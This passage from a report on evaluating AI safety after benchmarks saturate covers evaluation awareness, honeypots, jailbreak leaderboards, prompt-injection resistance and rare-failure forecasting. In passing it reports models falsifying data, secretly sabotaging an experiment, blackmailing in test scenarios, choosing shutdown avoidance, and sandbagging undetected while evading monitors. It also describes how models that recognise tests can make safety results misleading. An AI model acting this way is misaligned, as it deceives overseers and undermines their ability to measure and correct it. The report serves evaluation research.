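| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Lynch and colleagues' AI company scenario | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Lynch and colleagues' AI company scenario | Models from developers other than Google | 0% to 10% |

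Some evaluators have already been unable to draw conclusions because models so often suspected they were being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model for the same reason.

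Anthropic's later run of perfect scores has this problem too, since it starts with Haiku 4.5. In that model's system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results from the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often identified them as tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real emergencies.

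A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and a simple check is to compare runs with and without it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34, or 53% fewer. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced suspicion, Astra received about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

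Voiced awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement on these tasks, and the totals also support this. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it voiced suspicion, and would otherwise have been flagged on those tasks at GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate, awareness would have removed about seven flags (9.6% of 73), but Astra had 39 fewer. This estimate of seven would be too low if Astra was most suspicious on the tasks where it was most likely to misbehave.

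Unspoken awareness of being tested is harder to rule out, particularly in Astra, which has unusual control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as alternating upper and lower case, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, among chains of thought of similar length. GPT-6 Sol succeeded 23.2% of the time and also scored zero on the honeypot test, so that score doesn't require Astra's degree of control. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, even if it isn't trying to hide that it has.

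In the honeypot evaluation, a model will almost inevitably know it is being tested, because a hacking challenge with a hidden flag is openly an exercise. The result could be invalid, however, if the model recognises the trap. OpenAI therefore instructed its monitor to distinguish between the two kinds of awareness when it looked for cases in which such reasoning had shaped the model's behaviour. Astra often reasoned about whether its task was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed, but still attacked in more than half of cases.

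Awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing it does in a simulation can cause real harm. Astra often considered that the UK institute's challenges might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how this affected Astra's attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most suspicious model in the study by Lynch and colleagues, secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

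A stronger method is to change the model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, then shift them toward the real-use pattern while the model responds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who found that such an intervention can weaken test-specific behaviour and make responses more like those in deployment. If failures return after the shift, the clean score depended at least partly on the model recognising the test. The evaluator also needs a control with an unrelated change of the same size, since disturbing a model's activations might cause failures by itself.

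Activations can also reveal awareness that the model never mentions. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that Anthropic used a method for translating activations into readable text and found unspoken awareness in cases where Claude chose not to blackmail. This shows that counts of voiced awareness can be too low, but not that Claude would have blackmailed anyone without that awareness.

### When saturation is good news

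Treating every perfect score as a sign of concealment would be a mistake. If evaluators take a 55% failure rate as evidence of misalignment and a 0% rate as evidence that the model is hiding something, no result could count in the model's favour.

A pass should increase confidence, by an amount that depends on how easily a badly behaved model could pass too. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or willing to attack a honeypot. A trustworthy model always passes, while a willing one passes only when it recognises the trap. If it does so 40% of the time, the probability that the model is trustworthy after one pass is

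0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%

If a model that is willing to misbehave recognises the trap 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is unwilling only from 50% to 53%. The result is still favourable, but it is very weak evidence.

The blackmail scenarios are a good example of real progress. Anthropic traced the failures largely to its safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and not covered agents with tools. It changed the training and the failures stopped. In smaller experiments, models that were better aligned before further reinforcement learning (training by reward) remained better aligned than the others, including on the broader assessment. A developer that finds a fault, identifies a likely cause and fixes it should expect the original test to saturate.

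Astra also improved on tests that it did not saturate. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the rate of harmful outcomes was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra, both without OpenAI's added rules on when to ask for approval. If the flags in the coding simulation are independent, the drop from 73 to 34 is also too large to be due to chance.

These results support the claim that Astra behaves better, but suggest a smaller improvement than the honeypot does. Serious flags fell by about half in simulated coding work, while honeypot attacks disappeared. Some behaviour got worse, with Astra receiving more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

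The zeros also hide differences within the GPT-6 generation. GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on the honeypot, but it had only 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which planted improper instructions on a message board, GPT-6 Sol carried out the specified unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra never did.

### Checks that separate the explanations

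Because the explanations can overlap, an evaluator has to run all four checks even if the first one gives a clear answer.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour improved | Run unfamiliar tests built after training, and replay tasks from real use | Failures also fall there, including when the model shows no sign of awareness | The new tests may resemble the training data, or be easy to recognise |
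| The model trained on the test or close variants | Compare the old items with new items of the same kind, then with different situations that test the same principle | Failures are rare on the old items but common on the others | The new items may simply be harder |
| The model recognises the test | Compare runs with and without voiced suspicion, then reduce awareness by changing activations or making the test more realistic | Failures return as awareness falls | The model may not voice its suspicion, and changing activations may cause failures by itself |
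| General ability raised the score | Compare equally able models from different generations, and correlate safety with capability across many models | Scores follow ability, whatever the generation or safety training | Developers often improve ability and safety training together |

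## Getting more information from a saturated test

A test with near-perfect scores can still separate models if the evaluator repeats the items, measures how much work it takes to cause a failure, estimates how close each model came to failing, or reads what each model did in the runs it passed. The evaluator therefore doesn't always need new items.

### Success over many attempts

OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file to get an agent to follow them. It has dropped two older tests because recent models saturated them. On the current test, the average share of queries on which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra.

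That is a gain of less than four percentage points, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, a model that resists a share q of single attempts will resist all of n attempts with probability qⁿ. For 100 attempts, this gives

0.9623¹⁰⁰ = 0.02 and 0.9979¹⁰⁰ = 0.81

The last row of the table uses Astra's score on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

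| Resists one attempt | Resists all of 10 | Resists all of 100 | Resists all of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.23% | 68% | 2% | About 0% |
| 99.79% | 98% | 81% | 12% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation makes a small difference easier to see, but it adds no evidence. The first two rows differ by 4 points after one attempt, 79 after 100 and 12 after 1,000, and all three gaps come from the same two averages. An evaluator who chooses n, the number of attempts, after seeing the results can make the same improvement look small or large. Evaluators should base n on how people will use the model, for example on how many times a day an agent will open a page that an attacker could have written.

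The evaluator has to run the repeated attempts to learn something new, because real attempts are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. Suppose the model in the first row always fails on 3.77% of scenarios and never fails on the rest. Its average is still 96.23%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario it has held out in 96.23% of them, rather than the 2% the formula predicts. Real models fall somewhere in between, since failures tend to cluster on a few prompts. But if an attacker learns from each refusal, the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, and the model can do worse than the formula predicts.

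Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested Astra repeatedly with 1,810 selected prompt injections. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success and was independent of the others, these figures would correspond to success rates of 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. If a model's measured rate for a single attempt is higher than this, its failures are concentrated in particular scenarios, and developers can focus on those.

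OpenAI also uses this kind of score for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to help with something it would normally refuse. Its automated attackers talk with the model and adapt to its answers. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### The effort needed to cause a failure

An evaluator can keep attacking a model until it fails and report the cost, instead of fixing the number of attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, did this for four models in July 2026.

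The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The attacks drew on 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts assembled another 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and only the attacks that passed again went on to the full set of 72.

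| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on how cost is defined. The simplest definition is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cost in the cyber domain at $24. The full report also estimates what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend. It multiplies the price of a query, the number of queries per attack and the number of attacks the attacker would need to try, then corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. This method puts Grok's cyber cost at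 $206. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of this second method, the amounts changed several-fold but the order of the models stayed the same.

If testing finds no jailbreaks, either method would require dividing by zero, so the report uses the rule of three to give a lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such attacks would, which means an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average. The report states with 95% confidence that an attacker must spend at least $14,200, which is too strong because the limit applies to the average cost. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would still have a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak in the first 100 attempts.

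The lower limit also can't rank the models that reach it. It is $14,200 in every domain for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and also for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search found nothing. This figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either, so the new measure was already saturated for these two developers when it came out. The measure was more informative about Grok, where the change from version 4.3 to 4.5 removed all ten biological jailbreaks that experts had found but left as many or more in the other domains.

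The zeros also depend on the grader. FAR.AI's experts checked 600 responses and found that the automated grader had missed 23.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to be recorded as working 75% of the time. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models, and the grader missed similar shares of harmful responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. But the sample contained no harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't show how many the grader would miss from models like these.

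In its announcement, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's answers, and the figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools.

Time is another measure of effort. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke every model it tested. A pass-or-fail score would therefore have shown no progress, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

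Evaluators could adapt this approach to misbehaviour that nobody asks for. They could count how many versions of a workplace scenario an automated search tries before an agent exceeds its authority, provided they use the same search for every model.

### Forecasting rare failures

A model that passes every item may have come much closer to failing some than others. One prompt might produce a bad response once in 50 runs and another once in a million, but if each is run only once, the model will probably pass both. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of limited size.

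Their method starts by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator can run the prompt many times and count, or, with access to the model's internal probabilities, calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer. Each probability p is then converted into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

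ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the evaluator sets S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converts this score back into a probability.

In practice, if p is the failure rate of the worst prompt, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst one fails 1% of the time and the tenth-worst 0.1% of the time. The tenth-worst rate estimates the worst rate in a set of 100 prompts, so going from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduces −ln p from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast multiplies −ln p by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

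| Number of prompts | −ln p | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% | Forecast |

The rule of three, by contrast, would give the evaluator only an upper limit on the average failure rate. The evaluator would not learn from it that somebody among a million users is likely to find a prompt that works one time in four.

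Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of models and test sizes, some with as few as 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

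The study also forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. It did so under 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) that gave it various jobs and personalities. The study forecast how often a system prompt would make the model prefer the misaligned option, using only test sets in which none had. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A forecast off by a factor of 11 can distinguish one bad system prompt in a thousand from one in a million, but it can't show that a new model has halved the rate. A model's choices in a quiz may also differ from its actions as an agent.

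The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or if attackers invent something new, the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, but a popular chatbot receives many more. The method also needs ten points to fit its line. In the experiments that relied on repeated runs, the researchers sampled each prompt 100 times, and 500 times for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any failures. If a model still doesn't fail, the method can't produce a forecast.

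### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts may differ even when every result is a pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a study published in October 2026, tested whether the transcripts show which models are more capable.

To check its predictions, the study simulated saturation with existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, it counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. It then used the remaining, harder items to measure each new model's true ability on a scale from item response theory (the family of ability curves described earlier). The prediction methods received only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated item, so every model appeared to have a perfect record.

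The 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, all had openly available weights and visible reasoning. The methods could use the known abilities of seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year.

The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same item, in both orders, and decides which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models show how strongly its preferences track real differences in ability. The target's ability is then estimated as

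ability of the reference model + ln((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) / k

where k is the judge's sensitivity. If the judge prefers the target in 30 of 40 comparisons, the logarithm is 1.04, and with a k of 0.5 the target would be 2.1 units above the reference. The final estimate is a weighted average over all reference models and benchmarks.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Assume that every new model equals the average reference model | 1.37 |
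| Convert transcripts into numerical summaries of their text | 1.01 |
| Have a judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Count features such as length and expressions of doubt | 0.86 |
| Have a judge compare two transcripts | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error 5.3-fold, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. It was also the only method significantly better than the baseline in a test that also penalised unstable predictions. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't account for new models usually being better than old ones.

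The method worked best where models act as agents. When each domain was analyzed separately, only coding and cybersecurity showed a significant improvement. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, which is a problem because most leading developers don't publish their models' reasoning. With the reasoning hidden for all models, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

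Pairwise judging failed badly on the first wave of reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought. In mathematics, with judges and reference models from late 2024, it underestimated all five reasoning models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37. The relation between a transcript's appearance and the model's ability had changed in a way the judges could not have learned from older models. In science and mathematics, where the study went back to early 2024, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests.

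More transcripts don't necessarily help. In mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more items, probably because it kept making the same mistake. An example from the study suggests what such a mistake could look like. Two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the one that wrote out a derivation. That model was the more capable one, but the judge missed an error in its derivation. A judge that rewards the appearance of rigour will pick the better model only as long as better models write that way.

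### Using transcripts to measure alignment

There is some evidence that transcripts of passing runs also contain information about behaviour. Astra never attacked the honeypot in OpenAI's hacking evaluation, but OpenAI also checked whether agents thought about finding and contacting other agents, a concern raised by the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about this in 43% of a sample of runs and Astra in under 4%. In 0.2% of runs, Astra arguably tried to make contact. A test with no failures therefore still produced a rate that a later model could improve on. Nobody has shown that such thoughts predict how often a model will misbehave elsewhere.

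An evaluator could find out by repeating the October study on behaviour instead of ability. The judge would read only passing transcripts from a saturated alignment test, and the evaluator would check the judge's predictions against a test that the same models still fail, such as the one with access warnings. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra alone would not be enough, because the October study needed seven or eight models just to calibrate the judge. Developers would therefore probably have to share transcripts.

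The predictions would also have to be better than predictions based on ability alone. Otherwise the judge might only be recognising the stronger model, and the result would be another case of safetywashing. Pairs of equally able models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, would be particularly useful for checking this.

Concealment is a bigger problem when testing alignment than when testing ability. A weak model can't easily write a proof it can't work out, but a model willing to misbehave can still write considerate reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could deliberately underperform without being detected when told to evade the monitors. Cleaner transcripts from Astra may therefore mean that its intentions are better or that it is revealing less. Researchers could test a judge on models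 deliberately trained to misbehave while keeping their reasoning clean.

The judge would also have to score models accurately when they had been trained in new ways, which is where the ability study failed. If a model had been trained on responses that reason about values, as Anthropic has done, a judge calibrated on older models might reward any mention of values, whether or not the model's behaviour had improved. A convincing trial would therefore include at least one generation of models trained with a method that was new to the judge.

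## Building a harder set from cases that earlier models got wrong

If repeated runs and transcripts still can't separate the best models, the evaluator needs new items. A common way to find hard ones is adversarial filtering, which keeps the items that an earlier model got wrong.

### From a pool of candidates to a frozen set

The evaluator first collects candidate cases, usually thousands of them, because a good model fails very few. They can come from real conversations, from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, from another language model, or sometimes from user reports. For example, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors by an earlier model, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

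The filter model then responds to every candidate prompt, and the evaluator keeps the ones the model fails. In the earlier example, Model B failed 2% of 5,000 prompts, which left 100 for the new test. An evaluator with two filter models also has to decide whether to keep only the prompts that both models fail or every prompt that at least one fails. If each model fails 100 prompts and 40 of these are the same, the first rule gives a test of 40 prompts and the second a test of 160.

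Next, people check the failures, because filtering concentrates the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader catches every bad response but also flags 1% of the good ones. Of Model B's 4,900 good responses, it would flag 49, along with the 100 real failures. Those 49 errors would raise the measured failure rate on the full pool only from 2% to 3%, but they would make up about a third of the filtered set.

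Finally, the evaluator freezes the items, the grading instructions and the policy that defines a failure. The evaluator then tests every model on this version, including the filter model, because its failures in the selection run can't serve as its score.

### Programs, people and pruning

AFLite, a filtering program that Le Bras and colleagues described in 2020, removes items that a model can answer from superficial patterns. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, for example, the word "not" may be enough to predict the answer. The program turns each item into a list of numbers and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It then deletes the items that the classifiers most often get right without having trained on them, and repeats the process until few predictable items remain. On SNLI, a well-known set of sentence pairs, this reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa,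 a 2019 language model, from 92% to 62%. The method needs a large pool of items with fixed correct answers, which most alignment tests don't have.

Dynabench, a website that Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, has people write the items instead. A contributor writes an example, sees how a live model responds, and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake that another person would not. Other people then check the example. This can uncover weaknesses that no existing pool of items covers, but it is slow, and contributors may keep reusing a trick that works. OpenAI has used a similar source for its jailbreak tests. Its older test inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, and the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 release already scored between 0.995 and 0.999 on it. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced that test with one built from attacks developed in its red-teaming exercises,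 in which testers act as attackers.

Pruning an existing test takes the least work. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) pruned three multiple-choice tests, using seven open models from different organisations as filters. They counted a question as easy if all seven models answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence, and deleted a random 90% of the easy questions. They also deleted questions that all seven could answer from the answer options alone, since this suggests contamination, and half of the questions in each group of near-duplicates.

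| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Best model before | Best model after | Rank correlation of 29 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 | 1,097 | 93.9% | 83.0% | 0.951 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 14,042 | 8,000 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1,221 | 802 | 88.5% | 84.5% | 0.965 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that these tests may not need to be retired yet. But scores have to fall when someone removes the questions that every strong model gets right. On ARC, pruning made the test quicker to run but no better at telling the two best models apart. The gap between them shrank from about 18 questions to about 12, and it grew from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points only because the pruned test has fewer questions.

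The pruned tests agreed slightly better with people's preferences in two of three cases. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between pairs of responses, rose from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC and from 0.764 to 0.776 for MMLU. For CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.666 to 0.660.

Pruning also raises the share of questions with errors in the answer key. If 1% of the ARC questions (35 questions) had a wrong answer marked as correct, nearly all of them would remain after pruning, because seven strong models would rarely agree on the same wrong answer. Those questions would then make up 3.2% of the smaller test. Gupta and colleagues tried to detect such errors automatically, but the results were unsatisfactory.

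### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was an early test related to honesty that used a filter model. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released it in 2021 with 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model that has learned from human writing may repeat the popular belief that this causes arthritis.

The researchers asked the largest version of GPT-3 each of their first questions several times and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on GPT-3.

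Models generally gave fewer true answers to the filtered questions than to the unfiltered ones. This difference isn't a clean measure of the filter's effect, because the researchers already knew what tended to fool GPT-3 when they wrote the unfiltered questions. Models from other families, not used in the selection, also did badly on the test, so the questions didn't only exploit weaknesses specific to GPT-3. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

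Later models did much better, but the reasons are hard to separate. The questions have been public since 2021, and Ren and colleagues found that scores closely followed general capability. The multiple-choice version also had a flaw that filtering against GPT-3's written answers could not have revealed. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that someone following simple rules could pick the right option about 80% of the time without seeing the question. The test's creators then recommended a new version with two options per question. In the survey by Akhtar and colleagues, however, the original test could still distinguish between its top models.

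### OpenAI's Standard, Challenging and Production sets

OpenAI has replaced its test of forbidden requests more than once. It reported in the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) that models performed close to perfectly on its Standard set, and it added a Challenging set to measure further progress. A score is the share of responses with no unsafe content.

| Set | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
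| Standard | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Challenging | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o's and o1's scores differed by one percentage point on the Standard set and by 21 on the Challenging set. The Standard set was saturated only for harmful requests, because the models wrongly refused between 7% and 10% of its harmless ones.

In August 2025, the GPT-5 system card listed only two test sets, the Standard set and the harder Production Benchmarks. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the Standard set. It built the Production Benchmarks from cases where its models had responded poorly. The conversations in the harder set resemble real ones, and most have several turns.

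OpenAI attributed the main reasoning model's small differences on the Standard set to chance. On the new set, the Production Benchmarks, the faster model in the same release did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crimes, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation responses and judged that they broke the policy in minor ways.

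The GPT-5.5 card gives the scores for four successive reasoning models.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.008 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | +0.032 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | −0.075 |
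| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | −0.075 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | −0.028 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | +0.015 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.008 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 | −0.025 |

Most of the progress came with GPT-5.2, which improved in every category that had room for improvement. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories. OpenAI describes the two models as on par and says that most of the declines were not statistically significant.

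The two largest declines are less alarming than they look. OpenAI found that the low score in the hate category came from requests to translate text with forbidden content, and its policies allow such translation. A check by hand should remove mistaken failures like these. OpenAI's published extremism scores for various models all correspond to whole numbers of failures in 53 conversations, so the category probably has about 53. If so, GPT-5.5 failed four and GPT-5.4 failed none, a difference that chance could explain. Three models in a row had also scored 1.000 in this category, so part of the harder set was saturated too.

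### What changed in 2026

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 scores 0.940 for violent illicit behaviour, down from 0.979 in April, and 1.000 for hate, up from 0.868. OpenAI had merged harassment into hate, and it notes that models, policies, graders and datasets all change over time. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are unchanged, even for hate, so OpenAI evidently didn't rescore those models on the merged category.

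Comparing the two cards can therefore give a false result. In the July table, the failure rate for violent illicit behaviour rose from 6.0% for GPT-5.5 to 6.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.934. Comparing Sol's score with GPT-5.5's score from April would suggest that the failure rate had tripled, from 2.1% to 6.6%. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the difficulty of the prompts but complained that many of the card's measurements were incompatible with earlier ones.

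The July card shows one clear weakness, in the category that OpenAI had renamed from violence to gore. GPT-5.5 scored 0.800, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored 0.600 and 0.585. OpenAI says that performance was similar except on gore.

Scores on the set have also changed between updates of a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement to the card, includes scores for the faster "Instant" models that answer everyday questions in ChatGPT.

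| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 |

Both the decline and the recovery would be hard to see on a test that every model passes 99% of the time. However, a decline on a hard set doesn't always mean that users are worse off. On simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had also built around past failures, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, significantly below the 0.967 of the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users.

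OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Production Benchmarks. The smaller GPT-6 models performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI now calls the measure "safe completion rate" and counts a model's actions as well as its words. Scores changed much less between these generations on the Production Benchmarks than on a second set in the same card, made up of jailbreaks that attacking models had created to defeat earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

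| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI points out that the low scores on the left are partly due to selection, because the attackers had practised on earlier models. Astra's training also included attacks of this kind. To check whether Astra resists attacks it wasn't trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra already scores above 90% in every category, so this set may not distinguish between its successors for long.

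### Choices that shape the set

The models used to select the cases determine which weaknesses the test can find. Using a single model is simple, but the set may then be full of cases that reflect that model's quirks. For a fairness test in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had shown a high rate of bias. Because these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. This assumes that the same factor holds for every later model.

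Using several filter models from different developers makes the set less dependent on any one of them. Adding more also leaves a larger set. Gupta and colleagues removed an average of 72.9% of ARC with four filter models and 68.9% with seven, because four models agree more often than seven. The filter models also need to be recent, or the new test may be saturated from the start.

The number of runs per item matters because a model may fail the same prompt only some of the time. The table shows the chance that an item enters the set under three rules.

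| How often the filter model fails the item | Fails a single run | Fails at least one of 10 runs | Fails at least five of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

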